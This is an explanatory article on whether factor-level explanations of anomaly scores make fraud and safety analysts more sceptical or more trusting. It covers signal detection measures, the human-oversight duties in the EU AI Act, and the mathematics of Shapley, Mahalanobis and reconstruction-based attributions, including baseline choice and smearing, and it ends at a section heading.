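# Factor-level explanations for anomaly scores: do they make analysts sceptical or trusting?

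## Background: reviewing alerts, and what counts as scepticism or blind trust

Banks, hospitals and network security teams use software to monitor far more cases than their staff could inspect. The software gives each case an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from what is normal or expected. Cases that score above a threshold become alerts, which a person reviews. An alert is true if it identifies a real problem, such as a payment by a thief or a patient who is about to deteriorate, and false otherwise. Some systems also show the reviewer a factor-level explanation, which lists the inputs behind the score and how much each one raised or lowered it. These explanations could make reviewers more sceptical or more trusting of alerts, and either change could improve or worsen their decisions.

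### From score to decision

In an invented example, a customer's account sends £1,840 at 2:14 in the morning to a payee it has never paid, from a phone the bank has not seen. Before the money leaves, the bank's fraud model uses the payment details and the account's history to score the payment 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank has set its threshold at 0.80, so the software holds the payment and puts it in a queue. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also hold up more honest customers.

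An analyst opens the case, sees the score, the payment details and the account history, and may ring the customer. The analyst then allows the payment, declines it, or escalates it to a specialist. Allowing the payment dismisses the alert, and declining it upholds the alert. Escalation leaves the alert open and takes up the specialist's time, and the calculations below count it as upholding.

With a factor list, the same alert might look like this:

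| Factor | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Average score over past payments (starting point) | 0.12 |
| Payee is new to this account | +0.31 |
| Phone is new to the bank | +0.24 |
| Amount is well above the customer's usual | +0.19 |
| Time of day | +0.11 |
| Account has been open for nine years | −0.06 |
| Score | 0.91 |

Each amount is an attribution. Many systems use Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over all the sets of other factors it could join. An attribution describes the model's scoring, so the +0.24 means that the unfamiliar phone raised the score, but doesn't show whether a thief is using it. An innocent trip could account for nearly the whole score if the customer bought the phone at an airport, flew across several time zones and is now paying the deposit on a holiday flat.

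Much of the evidence on explained alerts concerns trained classifiers rather than unsupervised anomaly detectors. A trained classifier learns from past cases that people have labelled as fraudulent or honest, so a high score means that the payment resembles earlier frauds. An unsupervised detector learns without labels what most payments look like and scores each new one by its distance from that pattern, so a high score means only that the payment is unusual. A reason such as "+0.31 for a new payee" therefore reflects a link with past fraud in a classifier but only rarity in an unsupervised detector, where the analyst has to judge whether the rarity suggests fraud. Experiments with classifiers do not show how well people judge reasons that amount to "this is rare", and the error rates they report may not apply to unsupervised detectors.

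### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the two kinds of error it produces. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst declines an honest customer's payment because the model flagged it. An omission error is missing something the aid did not flag. Most omissions on a fraud desk concern payments that never reach the queue, but a factor list can also lead to omissions within a single case. If someone changed the account's postal address two days earlier and the model has no input for address changes, an analyst who checks only the listed factors will miss the change.

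Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They consider reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The model has flagged every item in an alert queue, so an analyst overrelies on it by upholding a false alert and underrelies on it by dismissing a true one.

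Overreliance and automation bias differ slightly. An analyst may check a false alert carefully and still uphold it because the evidence happens to point towards fraud. The decision is wrong and agrees with the system, but the analyst did not skip the checking. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The experts did better overall with the AI, but at a rate of about 7% they gave up a correct judgement of their own for a wrong one from the AI. A working fraud desk cannot easily copy this method, because each alert already includes the system's assessment when it reaches the analyst.

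### Two expectations about a visible reason

One expectation is that analysts can catch a bad reason if they can see it. They can't check a score of 0.91 on its own. The list shows that the unfamiliar phone contributed 0.24 of the score, and if the case notes record that the customer registered a new phone yesterday, the analyst can discount that part and reconsider the rest. If so, the list should help most with false alerts, where at least one reason ought to prove unconvincing when checked.

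The rival expectation is that showing reasons makes any alert look justified. The method divides whatever score the model produced among the factors, so a false alert gets as clear a list of reasons as a true one. A new payee, an odd hour and a large sum look like fraud even when there has been none. An analyst who would have hesitated over the score alone now has three reasons to put in the case file.

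More detail may also simply invite more doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes this among its hypotheses about language models that oversee AI recommendations shown with a trace of the reasoning. A convincing trace might make errors harder to catch, or a longer trace might give the overseer more steps to object to and lead it to reject more work, including sound work. Because the overseers are language models, the experiment applies to fraud analysts only by analogy. It is still useful to distinguish general doubt from better detection, because an analyst who grows suspicious of every list of factors looks vigilant but may be no better at finding fraud.

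### Why acceptance, trust and confidence are not enough

The easiest thing to measure on a review desk is the acceptance rate, the share of alerts that analysts uphold. If it falls after the bank adds factor lists, analysts have become more sceptical in some sense, but the rate does not show whether they are dismissing false alerts that they used to uphold or letting more thieves through.

Trust ratings have a different weakness. They record a person's attitude to the system as a whole, while reliance is what the person does case by case. Raees and Papangelis point out that the two can differ, since a person may trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. High agreement with a very accurate system can also look like good judgement when it is only compliance. Their review counts seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate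 reliance, five in which it made it worse and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

Confidence can lead people to rely on an AI too much or too little. In the pathology experiment, experts relied on the AI more if they felt more confident while working with it, and less if they had felt more confident working alone. A fraud analyst who reports feeling surer after reading a factor list might have found a decisive fact or just a reason to stop looking.

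### Sensitivity and criterion

Answering this question requires a measure that treats true and false alerts separately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an overseer can detect a problem only if the cues to it are accessible, observable and timely. A factor list changes which cues are easiest for an analyst to access.

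For an alert queue the calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of true alerts that the analyst upholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of false alerts that the analyst upholds. (A false alert is the model's mistake; a false alarm, in this vocabulary, is the analyst's.) The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

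d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the analyst tells true alerts from false ones. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with an alarm, the evidence for true and false alerts follows two bell curves of equal width, and d' is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the analyst does no better than chance. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the analyst demands before upholding an alert. It is positive for a demanding analyst and negative for a lenient one. The meaning of the sign depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, so a negative c there means a readiness to reject.

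An invented queue of 1,000 alerts has a base rate of 15%, so 150 are real frauds and 850 are honest payments. An analyst who sees only scores upholds 120 of the frauds and 340 of the honest payments. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate 0.40, with z values of about 0.84 and −0.25, so d' is about 1.1 and c about −0.29. The other rows of the table show three possible outcomes when the bank adds factor lists.

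| | Frauds upheld (of 150) | Honest payments upheld (of 850) | All upheld | d' | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 120 | 340 | 460 | 1.1 | −0.29 | 630 |
| Selective scepticism | 120 | 170 | 290 | 1.7 | 0.00 | 800 |
| Blanket scepticism | 96 | 194 | 290 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 752 |
| More trust | 135 | 488 | 623 | 1.1 | −0.73 | 497 |

Selective scepticism means doubting false alerts more than true ones. The analyst still stops 120 frauds and releases 170 more honest payments than before, so sensitivity rises. Blanket scepticism means doubting all alerts more. The analyst releases 146 more honest payments but lets 24 more frauds through, and sensitivity does not change. The acceptance rate drops from 46% to 29% in both cases, so a manager who watched only that rate could not tell them apart.

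Accuracy is little better as a guide when real problems are rare. Blanket scepticism raises the share of correct decisions from 63% to 75%, although the analyst is no better at telling fraud from honest payments. An analyst who dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 85% of the time but would stop no fraud. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false alerts will hide this effect, so its accuracy figures do not transfer directly to a queue like this one.

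A stricter criterion can sometimes be the better one. The best criterion depends on the base rate, on sensitivity and on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the invented queue the odds against fraud are 850 to 150, or about 5.7 to 1. If a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment cost the same, the analyst should uphold an alert only when the evidence is at least 5.7 times as likely under fraud as under an honest payment. For an analyst with a d' of 1.1, the best c is then about 1.6, far stricter than any in the table. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much, the best c falls to about −0.5, and the score-only analyst is already a little too strict. Judging whether a change in criterion is an improvement therefore requires knowing the costs, whereas a rise in sensitivity helps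 whatever they are.

The flag itself is also evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) works out that a person with an alarm should keep two criteria, a lenient one for cases the system has flagged and a strict one for the rest. To that extent, it is rational to lean towards the system. In an alert queue, however, the 15% base rate already reflects the flag, since fraud is much rarer among all payments. A factor list breaks down the same score that raised the alert, so an analyst who treats the list as independent evidence counts that score twice. The list can still point the analyst to something worth checking.

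Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give an example of the criterion changing without a significant change in accuracy. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked unaided. Others saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had calibrated to 70% accuracy. Compared with the unaided group, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, so both groups accepted a theme on less evidence. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the designs. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

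That result only weakly supports the worry that reasons make a claim easier to accept. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, the explanation appeared together with the uncertainty cues, and the recommendation could be yes or no, whereas in an alert queue it is always yes. Other researchers have run experiments with fraud analysts, using real transactions and factor lists.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

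Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it.

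In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act's duty requires only awareness of automation bias, not its absence. They also note that the duty falls on the company that builds the system, although workload, motivation and organisation on the user's side also cause the bias. They expect enforcement to be hard, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

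As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

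Article 14 would probably not apply to the payment in the example, because an AI system whose main purpose is fraud detection does not count as high-risk, according to a commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq. The European Commission, however, gives the example of a system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit, after which a case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent. It classes that system as high-risk because a flag can delay or block a person's benefits.

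## The mathematics of splitting a score into factors

Some anomaly scores are sums, so a factor-level explanation only has to list the terms. Most are not, and a designer needs a rule for how much of the score to assign to each factor. Different reasonable rules can give different lists for the same case.

### Scores that are already sums

A simple fraud system might add 30 points for a new payee, 25 for an unfamiliar phone and 15 for a payment at night, and raise an alert at 60. Hospital early-warning scores work the same way. British nurses use the National Early Warning Score 2 to find patients who are getting worse. They give each vital sign up to 3 points for its distance from the normal range and add them up. A patient with a pulse of 115 (2 points), a breathing rate of 22 (2), an oxygen saturation of 93% (2), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1) scores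 8, and a total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response.

The oxygen reading adds 2 points to the total of 8, and it would add 2 whatever the other readings were. If the nurse finds that a loose finger clip caused the reading, subtracting those 2 points gives the correct score of 6, which is below the emergency threshold.

The drawback is that a sum cannot account for combinations of factors. Many small payments in one day may be ordinary for a shop and odd for a pensioner, but a points system gives both the same number of points unless someone writes a rule combining payment pattern with customer type. Detectors that learn which combinations are normal catch more of these cases, but their scores are no longer a simple sum of separate contributions from each factor.

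### The Shapley value

When factors interact, the effect of one depends on which others are already in the calculation. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a score with p factors, the Shapley value of factor k is

φ_k = sum over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of factors that leaves out k, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in S count. The right-hand bracket is the marginal effect of k, the change in the score when k joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S come before k when the factors join one at a time in random order. With two factors there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of factor 1 is the average of its effects when it joins first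 and when it joins second.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, list three properties that only this division has in combination. First, the attributions add up to the whole score. Second, two factors with the same marginal effects get the same attribution. Third, if a factor's marginal effects are at least as large in one game as in another, its attribution is also at least as large in that game.

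These properties determine the division only after someone chooses v. A trained model needs a value for every input, so it is not obvious how to compute a score from only the factors in S. The usual solution is to replace each absent factor with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, describe the choice of baseline as often the most consequential in the whole procedure. They argue that a Shapley value reported without its baseline is not fully specified. The attributions add up to the score whichever baseline is used, so a correct sum is no evidence that the baseline suits the analyst's question.

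The other difficulty is the amount of computation. With p factors, each factor can be added to 2^(p−1) sets of the others, which is more than 500 million sets when p is 30. Most software therefore samples the sets, although TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for models made of decision trees.

### The squared Mahalanobis distance

For one widely used anomaly score the whole calculation collapses into a short formula. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for the way the factors normally move together:

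D² = sum over all j and k of (x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)ω_jk

Here x_j is the case's value on factor j and μ_j is that factor's mean. The ω_jk come from inverting the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the factors are uncorrelated, every ω_jk with j different from k is zero, and D² is a sum with one term per factor. If they are correlated, D² also contains terms for pairs of factors, and anyone listing contributions by factor has to decide how to allocate those terms.

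Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the mean as the baseline, so an absent factor takes the value μ. They prove that the Shapley value of factor k is then

φ_k = (x_k − μ_k) × sum over j of (x_j − μ_j)ω_jk

When factor k joins a set, it adds its own squared term plus twice its cross term with each factor already there. Any other factor j comes before k in half of all orders, so on average k is assigned half of their doubled cross term and j is assigned the other half. A computer can work out all the attributions while calculating D².

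Engineers already had this formula under the name "partial decomposition". Chemical plants and factories monitor hundreds of sensors with a single statistic. When it passes its limit, engineers draw a contribution plot, a bar chart of each sensor's share of the statistic. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) describes several ways to calculate the bars. One of them, partial decomposition, multiplies each sensor's deviation by a weighted sum of all the deviations. If the statistic is the full Mahalanobis distance, this equals the mean-baseline Shapley value.

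The form is still in use. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) splits its alarm statistic this way and gives each contribution its own threshold. In *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data*, Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues (2026) extend the Shapley version to measurements that form curves over time, so that an engineer can see which component was unusual and when.

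### One case, two baselines

Suppose a bank scores each account's day on two factors, the number of payments and their total value. It has standardised both, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One account has a day at (2.5, 1), with far more payments than usual but a total only moderately above average. For two standardised factors with correlation r, the formula for D² becomes

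D² = (x₁² − 2r x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

which here is (6.25 − 4 + 1) / 0.36, or 9.03. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser describe a common cutoff that, if the data follow a normal distribution, 2.5% of ordinary cases exceed. For two factors it is 7.38, so the day becomes an alert.

When the baseline is the mean, v is 0 with neither factor, 17.36 with only the number of payments, 2.78 with only the total, and 9.03 with both. The number of payments raises v by 17.36 if it is included first and by 6.25 if it is included second, an average of 11.81. The total raises v by 2.78 if it is included first and lowers it by 8.33 if it is included second, an average of −2.78.

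The alternative is to replace an absent factor with its conditional expectation, which is its expected value given the factors that are present. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected total for a payment count of 2.5 is 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0. The score for the number of payments alone is therefore the score of a day at (2.5, 2.0), which is 6.25, and the score for the total alone is 1. The same averaging now gives 7.14 for the number of payments and 1.89 for the total.

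The contribution of the total value has changed sign, although the case, the score and the cutoff are the same. An analyst with the first list would conclude that the number of payments explains the alert and that the total counts in the customer's favour. In the second list, the total is a modest reason for suspicion. Both lists are correct because they compare the actual total with different baselines. The account would have scored 17.36 with an average total, so the actual total lowered the score relative to that baseline. With the total that normally goes with so many payments, it would have scored 6.25 and not reached the queue, so relative to this second baseline the actual total raised the score enough to cause the alert.

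The second comparison is probably more useful to a fraud analyst. A thief testing a stolen card on small purchases makes many payments that add up to little, and the first list obscures this mismatch with a minus sign. But an analyst who sees +1.89 next to an above-average total in the second list might think the customer spent too much, when the total is low for that number of payments. Printing the expected value beside the actual one ("1.0, expected 2.0") would prevent that mistake.

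Neither list shows how the score would respond to a change, though Sarpong and Commey have found published work that misreads such lists in this way. With an average total, the score would be 8.33 higher, although a reader might infer a rise of only 2.78 from the attribution of −2.78.

The size of the attributions also depends on whether the software puts in one typical value or puts in the values from many past cases and averages the resulting scores. The table shows all four combinations for the same day, assuming normally distributed data.

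| What replaces an absent factor | Starting point | Number of payments | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mean | 0 | 11.81 | −2.78 |
| Its expected value, given the factors present | 0 | 7.14 | 1.89 |
| Values from all past cases | 2.00 | 10.81 | −3.78 |
| Values from past cases that match the factors present | 2.00 | 6.14 | 0.89 |

The last two rows start from 2.00 because that is the average score of past cases. The fraud list's starting point of 0.12 was also an average.

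With more factors, changing the reference point can produce an entirely different list of responsible factors. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give the example of a case at (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5) on five standardised factors, where each pair has a correlation of 0.9. With the mean as baseline, the attributions are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, and the last three factors look responsible. When they instead measure the case from a reference point that fits its other values, the attributions become 34.89, 7.07, −0.86, 1.28 and 4.88, and the first two factors stand out. The first factor is exactly average, so the mean-baseline formula multiplies by zero and gives it no attribution, even though an average value is unexpected when the last three factors are at 2 or more.

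### Which baseline to use

The same choice arises for every model with correlated inputs, and specialists disagree about it. The marginal, or interventional, version ignores the link between absent and present factors, while the conditional version accounts for it. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for models of tabular data, with the conditional version as a supplement where the correlation is meaningful. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published five months earlier, describes the conditional version as the standard.

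The argument for the marginal version is that it stays close to the model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that, under this version, an input the model never uses always gets an attribution of zero. The conditional version may give such an input a share because it carries information about an input the model does use. If a fraud model uses the customer's age and ignores how long the account has been open, a conditional list could still include the account's age, which would mislead an analyst who wants to know what the model responded to.

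The marginal version can be criticised for scoring combinations of inputs that do not occur. In the example, an artificial day with an extreme number of payments and an average total scores 17.36, nearly twice as much as the real day. A trained model may behave erratically on such inputs because its training data contained none like them. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that the marginal version can lead to wrong conclusions when inputs depend strongly on each other.

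Mayrhofer and Filzmoser defend the mean baseline partly by arguing that scoring some factors with the rest at their means is equivalent to scoring those factors by themselves. This is true only when the factors are uncorrelated. In the example, the number of payments scores 6.25 by itself but 17.36 with the total at its mean. Setting the total to its conditional expectation given the number of payments does give 6.25. They also argue, correctly, that the mean baseline makes the calculation fast.

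The conditional version is hard to apply to anomaly scores in practice. As Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, it requires an estimate of what normally accompanies the observed values, but an anomaly by definition has few precedents to learn from. They instead set the absent factors to the nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. The score that remains is the part that adjusting the absent factors cannot remove. For the Mahalanobis distance, an unrestricted search gives the conditional expectation again, and so 7.14 and 1.89. A separate search for every set of factors would take too long, so they run one search with nothing fixed and one for each factor, then average the results to approximate the rest. For 30 factors, this takes 31 searches instead of about a billion.

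Attributions can also divide the wrong quantity. Some systems raise an alert when an outcome differs from a model's prediction, for instance when a building uses more electricity than the weather suggests. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) argues that Shapley values and similar methods, when applied to the prediction, explain why the model expected the outcome it did and ignore the deviation that made the case anomalous.

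The best Shapley variant depends on whether the analyst is checking the model or investigating the case. Theory does not show which variant leads people to better decisions, so researchers have compared eight of them in a study with fraud analysts.

### Pairwise terms

Part of the trouble is that a factor list has no line for a combination. Written out in full, the example's score is

17.36 (number of payments) + 2.78 (total value) − 11.11 (the pair) = 9.03

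The Shapley value splits the pair term equally and subtracts 5.56 from each factor, which takes the total value from 2.78 to −2.78. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser propose showing pairs separately. For the Mahalanobis distance, their pairwise term is 2(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)ω_jk, which gives the −11.11. The term is negative because the two factors moved in the same direction, as they normally do, which made the day less strange. If the total had been 1 below average instead of 1 above, the pair term would have been +11.11 and the score 31.25.

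Pair terms are most useful when no single factor looks odd. On a day at (1.5, −1.5), each factor is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, yet the score is 22.5. A factor list assigns 11.25 to each factor, as though both were extreme. Showing the pair separately splits the score into 6.25, 6.25 and 10, so the analyst can see that the combination is the main oddity.

The baseline matters here as well. With the conditional expectation, the original case splits into 6.25 for the number of payments, 1 for the total and +1.78 for the pair. This version is easier to read because each single-factor amount is what that factor would score by itself, and the pair term is what the mismatch adds. Including pairs makes the explanation longer, however. Ten factors have 45 pairs, so a screen can show only the largest pair terms.

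### Smearing

Process engineers have long known about smearing, in which a fault in one variable inflates the contributions of healthy variables correlated with it. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.8, and the first develops a fault that adds 3 standard deviations to its reading while the second works properly. The table shows how four methods divide the anomaly score between the sensors, first when the healthy sensor is exactly at its mean and then when it has an ordinary reading half a standard deviation below its mean.

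| Method | Faulty sensor at 3 | Healthy sensor at 0 | Faulty sensor at 3 | Healthy sensor at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial decomposition (Shapley, mean baseline) | 25.00 | 0.00 | 28.33 | 4.03 |
| Complete decomposition | 20.00 | 5.00 | 23.47 | 8.89 |
| Reconstruction-based | 25.00 | 16.00 | 32.11 | 23.36 |
| Shapley, conditional expectation | 17.00 | 8.00 | 20.56 | 11.81 |

Complete decomposition transforms the deviations so that their squares add up to the statistic, then reports each square. The reconstruction-based method calculates how far the statistic would fall if one sensor's reading were replaced with the value that best fits the others. Its contributions need not add up to the score. In the first scenario they total 41, while the score is 25.

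A reading of −0.5 would score 0.25 by itself, but next to the faulty sensor it receives between 4 and 23, depending on the method. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues trace this to the weighted sum of all the variables that all three engineering methods include in every contribution. The weights are larger for variables that normally move together. Partial decomposition dampens the effect by multiplying the sum by the variable's own deviation, but it produces negative contributions that are hard to interpret.

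Smearing also breaks the check that worked for the early-warning score. In the first scenario, an engineer with the conditional list finds that sensor 1 is broken and subtracts its 17 points. The remaining 8 points are above the cutoff of 7.38, so the alarm still appears justified, but correcting sensor 1 would bring the score to zero. An analyst who dismisses one reason for a fraud alert can make the same mistake if that reason also raised the scores of the others.

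Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, prove that their method handles the easy case of a large fault in a single sensor. When the fault f in sensor j is large enough, the alarm comes almost entirely from that sensor. If M is the matrix that defines the statistic, the faulty sensor's contribution is M_jj f², and the contribution of a healthy sensor i is M_ij² f² / M_ii. Matrices of this kind always satisfy M_ij² ≤ M_ii M_jj, so the healthy sensor's contribution cannot be larger. Partial decomposition also succeeds, but for a different reason, which is that the faulty sensor's contribution grows with the square of the fault, while the contribution of a healthy sensor near its mean is multiplied by a small number.

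Complete decomposition has no such guarantee. Alcala and Qin describe three sensors whose readings normally satisfy one linear relation, in which each sensor has a weight. The alarm measures how far a case departs from that relation. Complete decomposition multiplies the same error by each sensor's squared weight. If the squared weights are 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09 and the third sensor fails, the first sensor gets about seven times the contribution of the broken one, however large the fault. The reconstruction-based method gives all three sensors equal contributions. This satisfies the theorem, which guarantees only that no healthy sensor will rank above the broken one, but the engineer can't tell from equal contributions which sensor to replace.

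When several sensors fail together, no method guarantees the right answer, because the faults mix inside each weighted sum and can cancel. For example, if both values in the case at (2.5, 1) came from faulty sensors, partial decomposition would give the second sensor −2.78. A healthy, unrelated sensor at its mean would get zero and rank above it.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. They generated data for six sensors driven by three hidden variables, with some noise, and fitted a model of normal operation to 2,000 samples. They then added faults of 0.1 to 4 units to one sensor or to two at once, with 3,000 faulty samples at each size. Their model used principal components, a small number of combined variables that summarise how the sensors usually move together. It produced two alarm statistics: T², which measures how extreme a case is within the usual pattern,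 and the squared prediction error, which measures how far it departs from that pattern. For comparison, they also ranked the sensors by how far each one was from its own mean, without using the model.

Contributions to the squared prediction error worked well for single faults. The reconstruction-based method and partial decomposition beat the simple ranking when the fault was small, and all three identified the faulty sensor 100% of the time when the fault was large. Complete decomposition did worse. With two faults, the simple ranking identified the faulty sensors most often overall, followed by partial decomposition, and the reconstruction-based method lost its lead. Complete decomposition of the squared prediction error never succeeded more than 7% of the time. Fitting the model with too many or too few components could lower the success rate further.

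They conclude that engineers should use all the variables together to detect faults but look at each variable separately to locate them, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning. The simulation favours that advice because each fault changed only the broken sensors' readings. But a fraud consisting of an unusual combination of values, such as the day at (1.5, −1.5), would be hard to see by looking at each variable separately.

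Alcala and Qin also worked out a normal range for each reconstruction-based contribution, but they warn that exceeding it does not identify the cause, because smearing can push healthy variables out of range too. The same objection applies to the separate thresholds in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*.

Shapley values can still attribute an anomaly to the wrong factor. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. Their anomaly score rises as the readings become less probable under normal conditions. As the attack grew, the probability that a test based on the Shapley value flagged the untouched first sensor approached one. A test that scored the first sensor by itself was unaffected. They also prove that the two tests are identical when the sensors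 are independent, so the extra computation has no benefit in that case.

For normally distributed data, their way of scoring subsets gives the same split as the conditional expectation, apart from a constant and a factor of one half. The baseline that gave the more sensible reading of the card-testing day is therefore also the one that implicates a healthy sensor here. This is hard to avoid, because the score shows only that the two values do not fit together. At (3, 0), the first sensor may be reading too high, or the second may have stuck at its average while the temperature in the plant rose. Correlations cannot distinguish these explanations, so somebody has to inspect the sensors.

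### Isolation forests and autoencoders

Many anomaly detectors have no formula as convenient as the Mahalanobis distance. An isolation forest consists of random decision trees. Each tree takes a small sample of past cases, picks a factor at random, divides the sample at a random value of that factor, and repeats this until every case is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual cases end up alone after fewer splits. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, give the score as

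s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits on the case's path and c is a constant that depends on the sample size. With samples of 256 cases, c is about 10.2 and the depth limit is 8. A case that needs three splits on average scores 0.82, and one that needs eight scores 0.58.

The random choice of factors makes the score hard to explain, since a factor may lie on a case's path by chance. Carletti and colleagues deal with this by comparing path lengths. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) sets out the version for single cases, in which each path adds 1/h − 1/h_max to the total of every factor on it, where h is now the path's length in that tree and h_max is the depth limit. With a limit of eight, a path of two splits adds 0.375 and a path of eight adds nothing. The method then divides each factor's total by the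 number of times the factor appeared, so factors that tend to lie on short paths have high values.

*Why Are You Weird?* (2021) objects that this rewards every split on a short path equally, although one split may have done nearly all of the isolating. It gives more credit to splits that separate the case from most of the others. Neither method truly divides the score among the factors. The amounts in the first method are never negative and do not add up to s, so they rank the factors without showing how much of the alert each one explains. Shapley values do add up, but they take far longer to compute and again require a choice of baseline. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) adds that a list of importances does not show which values would have been normal, which an analyst needs to know to judge whether a reason is convincing.

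Carletti and colleagues say their main goal is to increase users' trust. They expect users to supervise the system less, at least in non-critical settings, if the important factors match what people already believe. Such a match is a risky test of quality, because the factors given for a false alert can also fit those beliefs.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it approximately from them. It is trained on normal cases, so it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. This score seems to split exactly, with one squared difference for each factor.

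The sum is exact, but the largest term doesn't necessarily belong to the factor at fault. The network rebuilds every factor from the same compressed numbers, so one abnormal input can distort the rebuilt values of all the others. Takeishi and Kawahara note that normal features can show large errors when features usually correlated with them are abnormal. This is the same smearing that occurs with principal components, which also compress and rebuild the data. Their squared error for each sensor is the complete decomposition that stayed below 7% in the simulation with two faults. An autoencoder is nonlinear and may do better or worse, but it has no built-in protection against smearing.

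Designers can instead treat the whole reconstruction error as v and compute Shapley values, which requires a baseline that counts as normal. Takeishi and Kawahara find this baseline with their search for the lowest score. In tests on synthetic anomalies, their method often ranked the altered factor higher than other Shapley methods did, though not for every detector. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses the nearest normal case as the baseline and adds up how the score changes along the path from it to the anomaly, a technique called integrated gradients. For the Mahalanobis distance, a straight path from the mean would again give 11.81 and −2.78, so the method differs there only in its starting point.

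The score itself has a different weakness. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) discusses autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies almost perfectly, for example because the network has learned to copy its input. Such an anomaly may never raise an alert. If another factor does raise one, the abnormal value that the network copied will have an error near zero and appear at the bottom of the analyst's list.

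## Computational tests without human reviewers

Smearing or an unsuitable baseline can put the wrong factor at the top of a list. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running an explanation method on thousands of cases and scoring the lists it produces, without involving any analysts.

### Planted causes

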